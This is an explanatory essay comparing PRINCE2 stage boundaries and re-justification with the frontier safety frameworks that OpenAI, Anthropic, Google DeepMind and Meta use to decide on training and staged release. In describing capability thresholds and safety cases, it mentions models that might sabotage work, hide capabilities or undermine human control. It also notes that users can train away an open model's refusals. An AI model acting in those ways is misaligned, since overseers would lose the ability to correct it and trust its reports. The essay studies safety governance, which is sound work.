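# PRINCE2 stage boundaries and the staged release of frontier AI models: what re-justification adds to a safety review

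## What is a PRINCE2 stage boundary, and what are the stages of building an AI model?

PRINCE2 (PRojects IN Controlled Environments) is a project management method in which senior people authorise the work one part at a time. Each part is called a management stage, and the review at its end is a stage boundary. At this review, the senior people reconsider the project's purpose, remaining cost and risks, and decide whether it should continue.

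Companies that build frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable in existence, also work in steps. They train a model, train it further, test it, let their own staff use it and then release it to wider groups outside the company. The people running either kind of work have to decide when someone with the power to stop it should review it again, and what that person needs to see. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two practices.

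### Where the method comes from

In 1989 the Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency, which supported computing in the British government, adapted an existing method called PROMPT II and made it the standard for government IT projects, under the name PRINCE. PRINCE2 followed in 1996 as a method for projects of any kind, and it became a de facto standard in many British government departments and across the United Nations system. The Cabinet Office transferred the rights in 2013 to AXELOS, its joint venture with the outsourcing company Capita, and they passed in 2021 to PeopleCert, an examinations company.

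The current edition is the seventh, PRINCE2 7, which PeopleCert launched in London in October 2023 (PeopleCert, 2023). PeopleCert's *Retirement Updates* (2025) announced that certificates would carry the words "Version 7" from 15 January 2026 and that the official book would be revised to version 7.2.

According to *PRINCE2 7 What's New*, an undated guide to the revision, the seventh edition added a chapter on people and a seventh performance target, sustainability, and renamed the "themes" "practices". The seven processes kept their names and their relations to one another, so the sixth edition's manual, AXELOS's *Managing Successful Projects with PRINCE2* (2017), is still a sound guide to how a stage boundary works.

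PRINCE2's obligations have become looser. In 2017 AXELOS set minimum requirements, and a project that missed them was not following PRINCE2. Tanja van den Akker, who co-wrote the new edition, says in PeopleCert's *What's New in PRINCE2 7?* that no minimum requirements remain, only the principles and the agreed tolerances. PRINCE2 now relies more on the principle that a project must stay justified and on the limits its board sets.

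### Who decides

A PRINCE2 project involves four levels of management. The organisation that commissions the project (the "business layer" in the seventh edition) stays outside it and sets the overall limits. The project board directs the project, the project manager runs it from day to day, and team managers deliver the pieces. AXELOS wants three interests on the board: a business member who answers for value for money, a user member who represents the people who will work with the result, and a supplier member who represents those providing the skills and resources. AXELOS considers all three necessary because a project fails if it costs more than it brings in, it does not meet its users' needs, or its suppliers cannot build it.

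The business member is the project executive (called just the "executive" in PRINCE2 2017). PeopleCert's *The PRINCE2 Foundation Examination Sample Paper 1 Answers and Rationales* (2023), a set of model exam answers that quotes the current manual, describes the executive as the single point of accountability for the project. Board members also need to check that what the project manager tells them is right. They can do this themselves or appoint others, but they cannot appoint the project manager or anyone on the project team. This role, called project assurance, is independent of the project manager but not of the project.

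AXELOS defines a management stage as the section of a project that the manager is running for the board at any one time, after which the board reviews progress, the plan, the business case and the risks, and decides whether to continue. That decision makes it a management stage, whatever kind of work it contains. Every project has at least an initiation stage, in which the team works out the plan and the justification, and one delivery stage. Complex or risky projects need more stages. Shorter stages give the board more control but take up more of its time. Design, building and testing are technical divisions that AXELOS calls delivery steps, and each may end at a stage boundary or continue across one.

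### What happens at a stage boundary

The manager starts preparing while the stage is still running, so that the board can decide at or near its end. AXELOS sets out the work in roughly this order:

1. The manager plans the next stage in detail, in consultation with the people involved, and goes through the risk register, which is the maintained list of identified risks, their owners and the responses to them. The manager asks the owners how their responses are going.
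2. The manager updates the plan for the whole project with what the current stage really cost and how long it took, and with new forecasts for the rest.
3. The manager updates the business case, the documented reasons for the project, which sets the expected benefits against costs, time and risks.
4. The manager writes an end stage report. It covers whether the stage met its objectives, which products are finished and approved, how large the total exposure to risk now is, and whether the project can still meet its plan and its business case.
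5. The manager asks the board to approve the next stage.

The third step distinguishes a stage boundary from a progress meeting. The manager first checks whether the organisations involved have changed how much risk they will accept, then adds up the exposure in the risk register and compares it with that limit. Next, the manager compares the benefits achieved so far with those expected, and reviews those still to come in light of any change in scope, date or cost. The manager also checks whether the environment the finished product will go into has changed, since outside events can remove the justification for a project that is running exactly to plan. This list has barely changed in years. Project Management Basics, a website that reproduces parts of the 2009 manual, has it almost word for word.

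The board then holds what AXELOS calls an end stage assessment. Its members ask the manager to explain departures from the plan and to forecast the rest of the project. They check that the risk is still acceptable, that the next stage's plan is achievable, and that the updated business case still describes a viable project. They can approve the plan, committing resources for that one stage and setting its limits. They can send it back with guidance on what would make it acceptable. Or they can order a premature close, which ends the project in an orderly way ahead of schedule. A board that lacks the authority to close the project recommends closure to the organisation above it.

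If the board does nothing, the next stage does not start. Continuing takes a positive act, and each approval covers one stage only.

When a project is closed prematurely, the manager still goes through the closing process so that the project is not "simply abandoned", in the words PeopleCert quotes. The team makes provision for the open risks and issues, and everybody recognises that spending on the project should end. The board can also order closure before a stage boundary, either in response to a report of trouble or because the commissioning organisation instructs it to.

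### Continued business justification

The procedure is based on continued business justification, the first of PRINCE2's seven principles. In the 2017 manual, AXELOS breaks this principle into three requirements: there must be a justifiable reason for starting the project, that reason must be recorded and approved, and it must stay valid and be checked again during the project's life. The 2009 wording, as given in Project Management Basics' *PRINCE2 2009*, required the justification to remain valid but did not mention checking it again. This repeated check is re-justification, which uses current information to test whether the remaining work is worth its remaining cost and risk.

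A business case has to pass three tests, according to Taylor (2023), a co-author of PRINCE2 7. The project must be desirable, with a good balance of costs, benefits and risks; viable, meaning that the team can probably deliver the products; and achievable, meaning that using the products will probably bring the benefits. The third test is needed because a team can deliver a product without gaining the benefits. In an example from AXELOS, the product is a new sales system, the outcome is that orders go through faster and more accurately, and the benefits include costs 10 per cent lower and revenue 10 per cent higher each year.

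The business case records dis-benefits, which are outcomes that any stakeholder perceives as negative. Stakeholders can include communities, trade unions, interest groups and the media. A benefit, in the PRINCE2 7 wording that PeopleCert quotes, is an advantage as the investing organisation perceives it. The business case can therefore include harm to outsiders, but gains to outsiders count only if the investing organisation sees them as gains.

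The PRINCE2 rule is to stop a project that nobody can justify any longer. AXELOS calls stopping a positive contribution because the organisation can put the money and people into something more worthwhile. Taylor finds it perfectly acceptable to stop when the outcomes are out of reach or priorities have changed, as when a flood forces a government to move funds to rescue work. The 2009 manual, as reproduced by Project Management Basics, states that "A positive decision not to proceed is not failure", and AXELOS kept that sentence in 2017. The manual's next sentence defines failure as giving the board too little information to decide on.

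People still find it hard to stop a project. Edmonds (2020), in *Why your project needs continued business justification*, blames the sunk cost fallacy, in which an organisation justifies going on by what it has already spent. It follows that the test should count only future costs and benefits. Suppose a project has spent £8 million and needs another £5 million to deliver benefits that the team now forecasts at £6 million. The project will lose £7 million overall, but (leaving risk aside) the organisation should finish it, because the next £5 million buys £6 million of benefits. If the forecast drops to £4 million, the organisation should stop.

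Being late or over budget therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a project is still justified. Edmonds, a manager at AXELOS, gives the example of the Millennium Dome, which was finished on time and on budget but drew fewer visitors than its planners had predicted, and the London Eye, which was late and over budget but popular with visitors. The examples illustrate the point well, but Edmonds chose them with hindsight, and they are not evidence of how often boards stop a project that has lost its business case.

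The executive owns the business case throughout the project, though the project manager usually drafts and updates it. The senior user, who represents users on the project board, specifies the benefits and is later accountable for whether they are achieved. Project assurance checks the business case against events. But the executive must assure everyone concerned that the project is still desirable, viable and achievable, and must stop or change it, after a board review, when it no longer is. The executive also secures the funding, so the same person is responsible for both funding the project and ending it.

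The manager updates the business case throughout the project, replacing estimates with actual costs and checking how each new risk or issue affects it. But the board formally verifies it only at set points: before the initiation stage, when it authorises the project as a whole, at each stage boundary, and whenever it considers a new plan for a stage that has run into trouble. Between those points, the project continues under the board's last approval, within limits.

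### Tolerance and exception

Those limits are called tolerances, meaning how far work may deviate from plan before a decision must go to a higher level. PRINCE2 7 has a tolerance for each of its seven performance targets. The 2017 edition had six targets, and PRINCE2 7 added sustainability. In the table, the examples for quality, scope, benefits and risk are from AXELOS, and the other three are invented.

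| Target | Example, with its tolerance |
|---|---|
| Time | Finish in ten weeks, give or take one week |
| Cost | Spend £200,000, or up to 10 per cent more |
| Quality | A sports watch that works 50 metres under water, give or take 5 metres |
| Scope | All the mandatory features and at least half of the desirable ones |
| Benefits | Savings of at least 5 per cent in every branch and 7 per cent on average |
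| Risk | Expected cost of all threats below 10 per cent of the budget |
| Sustainability | Packaging from recycled material, with up to 5 per cent of anything else |

The ten-week stage has a budget of £200,000 and a cost limit of £220,000. In week four, the manager forecasts a final cost of £215,000. That is over budget but within the limit, so the manager deals with it and the board reads about it in a routine report. In week six, the forecast rises to £230,000. The team has spent only £130,000, but the stage is now in exception, because an exception is a forecast that a tolerance will be exceeded. The manager has to go to the board straight away instead of waiting until week ten.

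A rise in risk can also put a stage into exception without any overspending. Suppose the risk register lists two threats, a 25 per cent chance of losing £40,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing £60,000. Their expected cost is £10,000 plus £6,000, or £16,000, which is within the £20,000 limit. If the probability of the first threat doubles, the total rises to £26,000 and the stage is in exception, although neither threat has occurred.

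From that moment, under the 2017 manual, the stage no longer has the board's approval. Knowledge Train's *PRINCE2 processes*, a training company's diagram of the seventh edition, shows the usual steps. The manager writes an exception report, and the board may ask for an exception plan. The manager then writes the plan, the board approves or rejects it, and an approved plan replaces the old one. AXELOS also allows the board to widen the tolerance, close the project, or, if it has little confidence in the forecast, postpone the decision for a fixed time.

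Approving an exception plan counts as a stage boundary, and the board has to review the business case again before approving the plan. This is how PRINCE2 deals with surprises in the middle of a stage, and it means a project can gain a boundary that nobody scheduled. However, the manager will have no exception to report if they don't see the overrun coming, or if nobody set a limit on the thing that changes.

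### How developers build and release an AI model

The steps in building an AI model are much alike across the industry. In PRINCE2's terms, they are delivery steps. A step ends at something like a stage boundary if a person with authority makes a decision there, and that varies from one developer to another.

A large language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the parameters. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it.

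Before the main run, developers collect and filter the data, choose the size and design of the model, and test their choices on small models to help forecast how the large one will perform. In pretraining, the training program takes a stretch of text from an enormous collection, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The program aims to reduce the loss, which for a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 1.39 if *p* was 25 per cent and 0.69 if it was 50 per cent. After trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips over weeks or months, the developer has a base model. It has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, but it continues a text and does not reliably answer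 a request. Average loss falls fairly smoothly as models, data and computing power grow, but particular abilities are harder to forecast.

The later training, or post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. It often starts with examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a calculation gives the right result. Much of recent models' skill in mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools comes from this phase, which now takes a larger share of the computing used in training. Developers also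 use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Because post-training changes both what a model can do and what it will refuse to do, a test of the base model is a poor guide to the finished one.

Throughout both phases, the training program saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the parameters at a given moment. Their main purpose is to let the run resume from the last copy if machines fail. But a checkpoint is also a working model, so developers can test it, compare it with earlier ones, return to it if the run goes wrong, or start several different kinds of later training from it. It is a convenient place for a review because pausing there leaves chips idle and delays the run but keeps all the training done so far. However, the software saves checkpoints routinely, whether or not anyone examines them.

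Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. It can begin well before public release, and some models are never released. Engineers have the model write code, run experiments, produce training data or grade other models. Testing is hard to separate from use at this stage, because a model that writes part of the company's software is already having effects, some of which may carry over into the next model.

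Staged release means giving successively wider groups access to a model. Limited access goes to chosen people: outside specialists who look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, government testing bodies, or trusted customers. General access is open to anyone who signs up, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases the parameters stay on computers under the developer's control, so the developer can monitor requests, add filters, block an account, or change or withdraw the model, although it cannot undo what people have already done with the answers.

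With an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control. It publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Users gain privacy, independence from the supplier, and the freedom to study and adapt the model. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, and cannot recall it once thousands of them have copies. Users can also remove its refusals with some further training.

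This order is typical but not fixed. Some developers publish the weights on the day they announce a model, and others never publish them. One pretraining run may lead to several products over a year, each with its own later training, and a company may replace the model behind an app without changing the app's name. It is often hard to say where one AI model project ends and the next begins, whereas a PRINCE2 project has a definite end, when the board confirms what the project achieved and then disbands.

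## How do AI developers decide whether to continue training and whether to release?

It is hard to say where an AI model project begins and ends, so developers tie their decisions to what a model can do. Each large developer publishes a policy, called a frontier safety framework, that lists dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take if one of its models acquires them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic put the first framework into effect that September. Twelve companies now have one.

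Companies write these frameworks themselves, but the law has begun to give them some force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

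Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each keep their main rules in one document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. OpenAI's rules are spread across several documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and issued a companion, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover the Californian and European rules. By August the company was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the autumn it added guidelines for training and an account of its safeguards from training to release.

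### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. To set thresholds, developers imagine how someone could cause a catastrophe with a model's help, or how a model could cause one itself, and then ask which abilities the model would need. The table summarizes the main thresholds.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
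|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage; a separate threshold for novel weapons | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario, such as a small, low-skilled group carrying out the complex laboratory work |
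| Cyberattack | No threshold in this policy | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A substantial contribution to a threat scenario, such as cheaply finding and exploiting software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Loss of human control | Heavy reliance on a model that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control | Loss of the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, or to monitor it in operation |
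| Automated AI research | Ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress | AI progress well above historical rates because of the model, or ability to do the work of any Google team that improves AI | A route to losing control, if new abilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them |

Google DeepMind has two types of capability threshold. Critical capability levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm. Tracked capability levels, which it added in April 2026, are lower and trigger a lighter version of the same process. The table's threshold for loss of human control is a tracked level.

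Anthropic has had trouble defining a measurable threshold for its concern about automated research. Models would cross the threshold if they could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold would also be crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and AI's own contribution was a plausible cause. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed would more than double the gain in a year. If a normal year brings a threefold gain from more computing power and a threefold gain from better algorithms, the total gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

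In July 2026 Anthropic decided that if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, this does not count as a doubling, because overall progress stays level. It wants the threshold to mark the start of self-reinforcing AI improvement. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI during a slowdown and remain below the threshold, provided the models could not yet replace everyone.

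None of these three policies fixes the tests for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic explained in 2024 that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that the best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. It now looks for a strong argument about the level of risk. Meta picks its tests according to what a model can already do, so a model that writes code well enough will usually get a cybersecurity evaluation. It generally tests a version without safeguards to assess the worst case. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds, which its staff set low enough to give notice that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This flexibility is reasonable while the science is young, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the results.

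### Starting or continuing a training run

OpenAI has the most explicit procedure for this decision. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of later training in which the model's outputs are graded.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Stelling and colleagues explain that the argument for an AI model is typically that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

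Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the form. Its assessment of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. Several claims have sub-claims with their own evidence. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

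The fullest account of OpenAI's guidelines outside the company's own post is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The procedure works like this:

1. The training team writes the safety documentation. It has to cover how the team will keep the model from learning unwanted behaviour, how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor the run.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
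3. Senior leaders review the safety case. The reviewers include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs. A run also pauses automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within the time allowed.

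At OpenAI, the senior leader responsible for a training run is directly accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company takes this into account in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI wants its researchers to find the cause and the company to publish what they learn.

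Requiring a dissenting report lets reviewers see the safety case alongside the best objections an insider could find. Separate vetoes also help, because one reviewer with doubts can stop the run, whereas a committee deciding by majority could outvote that person. But the named reviewers are all OpenAI executives, and the oversight committee can see the safety case but has no vote on it. The dissenter is also judging colleagues' work, and how frank the report is will depend on how the company treats people who write unwelcome ones.

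The fourth step makes approval of a run depend on the particular safety claims that led reviewers to accept it. If one of those claims fails, the run is no longer justified, even if nothing has gone wrong and the next review is weeks away. For this to work, someone has to notice that a new finding bears on an earlier claim, which is easier if the claims are specific.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely OpenAI follows the guidelines. When OpenAI published them, it was still putting them into effect and expected to revise them within weeks. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds its own complexity.

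*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, criticises a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it fails to do so. One of Westover's two main objections is that a check on deployment may come too late, because the company would slow down only once the danger was close. The other is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so approvals would rest on ad hoc judgement under heavy pressure to continue.

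OpenAI's procedure partly answers the objection about timing, because the review happens before a training run continues, not only before release. The other objection applies at least as strongly, since Westover worries that even outside auditors would give way, and OpenAI leaves the decision to its own executives. A dissenting report makes it easier to spot a weak argument but can't provide a strong one if none exists.

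Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining how it decided whether to continue development and deployment in light of the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the report. The officer also approves relevant decisions about developing a model. Anthropic does not require a separate document before each training run.

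Anthropic's earlier rules were tied more closely to training. From October 2024 it planned a comprehensive assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had also promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower commitments to delay, which depend on where competitors stand. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that would be at its discretion.

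Google DeepMind automatically treats a model that has reached no threshold as acceptable for further development. It can also continue training a model that has reached one, as long as it judges that it has protected the model's parameters well enough against theft and tampering. It does not require the safeguards for release to be in place during further development, so it can train a model past a threshold without deciding whether it can use the model safely.

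Meta has a threshold, called "critical", that can stop training. A model reaches it if continued development could itself substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if the model would enable a threat scenario that nobody could carry out without it and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned deployment. Meta then continues development only if it has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta reasons that a model this dangerous needs such tight access restrictions that a team could not go on working on it normally.

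These rules may soon change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the speed of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed thresholds for all developers, and a company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate at each one before going further. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would lie and how a company would pass it.

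### Internal deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (computer environments cut off from other systems). During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. During external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. Internal deployment therefore has its own safeguards, but the company's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers internally deployed models only in some cases, to address the risk that they get around human oversight.

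Google DeepMind's rules for using a model internally depend on the type of danger. If the danger is misuse by outsiders, the company requires no deployment safeguards for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by its own staff. If the danger is that the model will automate AI research or undermine human control, "high-risk" internal deployments must wait until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The rules for these reviews don't define high-risk deployment, so someone must first decide whether a review is required. The company also repeats its misalignment assessment periodically once a model has reached the tracked level for stealth.

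Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment and describes that process in a section of its August *Risk Report*. Under its policy, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed in public. Its regular Risk Reports cover at least any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In them, the company also reviews whether its decisions to use such models internally since the previous report still seem reasonable given what it has learned since, though by then staff may have been using a model for weeks or months.

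Meta regularly assesses the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. Where it considers it appropriate, it gives the authorities a summary, and a faster update if it finds that dangerous abilities are increasing at an unprecedented rate. It publishes its main risk assessments only in connection with releases.

### Limited access

Developers relax some of their requirements when only a few outsiders will use a model. Google DeepMind normally assesses a new model against its thresholds before the first external deployment. It may skip that assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function would accept the risk even if the model had reached a threshold. This exception is sensible because outside specialists could not help test a model if the tests had to be finished before they got access, but it relies on the company's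 judgment of whom it can trust.

Meta distinguishes limited deployment from "controlled" deployment, in which a set percentage of a product's users get a model before everyone else. These users may be ordinary members of the public. If the model is reasonably likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones, Meta does a preliminary assessment before the trial, and if that shows materially higher risk, it adds safeguards before the trial begins. Meta later includes what it learned in the report that accompanies the full release.

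Anthropic requires an extra risk analysis when it "publicly" deploys a significantly more capable model. It is unclear whether that includes a release to selected customers, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. Limiting access means fewer people can use the model to do harm, but some of them may have a less restricted version than the public will ever get. In its November account, OpenAI treats all external deployment as one stage.

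### General access

Meta gives the clearest sequence of steps leading to release. Its framework divides the process into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide.

In the first stage, Meta records the model's expected capabilities, planned deployment, potential users and uses, anticipated benefits and computing needs. It then identifies similar existing models to use as a reference class, or baseline for comparison. It also holds workshops where experts try to think of new threats. If the model later does better than the reference class would suggest, Meta has a reason to test it further.

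In the second stage, staff assess the risks and test the model. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it to one of three levels based on its risk before safeguards. A "moderate or lower" model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios. A "high" model could substantially contribute to one once deployed. A "critical" model meets the conditions that can also stop development. Staff then add safeguards and check whether they work.

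In the last stage, Meta assesses the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the deployment. A model rated high or critical risk can be released only if the safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. Meta is slightly inconsistent about who decides. One passage says either officer can approve a model, while another requires approval from the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director. The Chief AI Officer probably makes the final decision.

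Google DeepMind tests a new model against its thresholds and treats it as acceptable if it has reached none of them. If the model has reached one, staff develop safeguards, try to break them, and write up the remaining risk. For a critical level, they add a safety case. The model can be deployed only after the governance function accepts the risk. Google DeepMind does not say who sits on this body or whether any one member can block a release. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin, and finds that the company still relies on its internal judgement with little outside accountability.

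Anthropic prepares its Risk Report on a schedule separate from its model releases. Each release is accompanied by a separate system card, which describes the model and its test results. Subject experts inside the company draft the Risk Report, and other staff look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy or develop next. The policy has no provision for disagreement between them. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if its argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

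Outside reviewers can comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports, but they do not make the decisions. Anthropic must get a full external review of a report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments will usually arrive after the chief executive has decided. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish earlier in future. According to Amodei, it has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November.

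OpenAI makes release decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Version 2, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Each reviewer under the September guidelines can veto a training run, but that does not by itself give them a veto over release.

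### What prompts a new review

An approval can go out of date because time passes, the model changes or someone learns something new about it. The developers differ in which of these they monitor.

| Developer | What prompts a new review or report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (training) | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run; a finding that could undermine the safety case |
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; public release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks |
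| Google DeepMind | First external deployment of a new model; a later version whose new abilities could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk; a model reaching an alert threshold |
| Meta | Release of a model trained from scratch; a major update or new tools that materially increase dangerous abilities; a serious incident; a change from closed to open release |

Anthropic is the only one of the four with a regular date for a full public assessment. With a fixed date, the review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem. But a report can be several months old when the company releases something new, so Anthropic adds separate analyses for large advances.

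Google DeepMind requires another full assessment of a new model version only if it meets two conditions. When a round of later training ends, staff check whether the model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. If so, they ask whether the change could materially undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks. Limiting full assessments this way saves effort on small updates, but each update in a series could seem too small to matter. Google DeepMind reduces that danger by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the one immediately before it.

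Meta presumes that a model with minor changes keeps the risk level of the original. It also treats a move from closed to open release as a reason to update its report, even if the model has not changed, since people can do more with a model they have downloaded.

### How an outside study graded the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers. They based their 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under four headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each of the 780 scores came with a quotation from the framework and a reason. Governance included decision-making, such as who can approve or reject a model.

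Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance. The median governance score was 20 per cent, making this the widest gap under any of the four headings. Companies seem able to adopt clear decision rules without waiting for new science, since at least one competitor has already committed to most of what the researchers wanted.

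The study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision to go ahead or stop, or who could veto it. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Outsiders can't predict what a company will do from a threshold that depends on whether harm is "severe" or risk is "acceptable".

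Few of the frameworks provided for an independent check on the decision. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

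The scores measure companies' written commitments. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or may ignore it, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Scoring also involves judgement, and some practices from aviation may not suit a technology this new. But the finding about unclear authority comes fairly directly from the texts, and it matters because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed a decision rule it never stated.

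The developers have since revised their documents, with mixed results on this point. Meta now names the two officers who can approve a model, and OpenAI's training guidelines identify reviewers who can each stop a run. Anthropic's Trust can now demand an external review and approve the reviewers, but Anthropic has also dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Google DeepMind has added a governance section in which it promises clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but doesn't say who holds them.

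## Does the staged release of a model resemble a PRINCE2 stage boundary?

A release stage widens the group of people who may use a model that already exists, whereas a PRINCE2 stage is work that nobody has done yet. A company that releases a model in steps does seem to act like a project board, because it gives permission for a little at a time and looks at the results before it gives more.

The purposes differ too. According to AXELOS, one reason for management stages is to let the board make key decisions before anyone does the detailed work of carrying them out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes staged release as spreading a release over "a predetermined amount of time" so that the developer can study possible harms and watch for misuse. This description assumes that the developer will finish the release.

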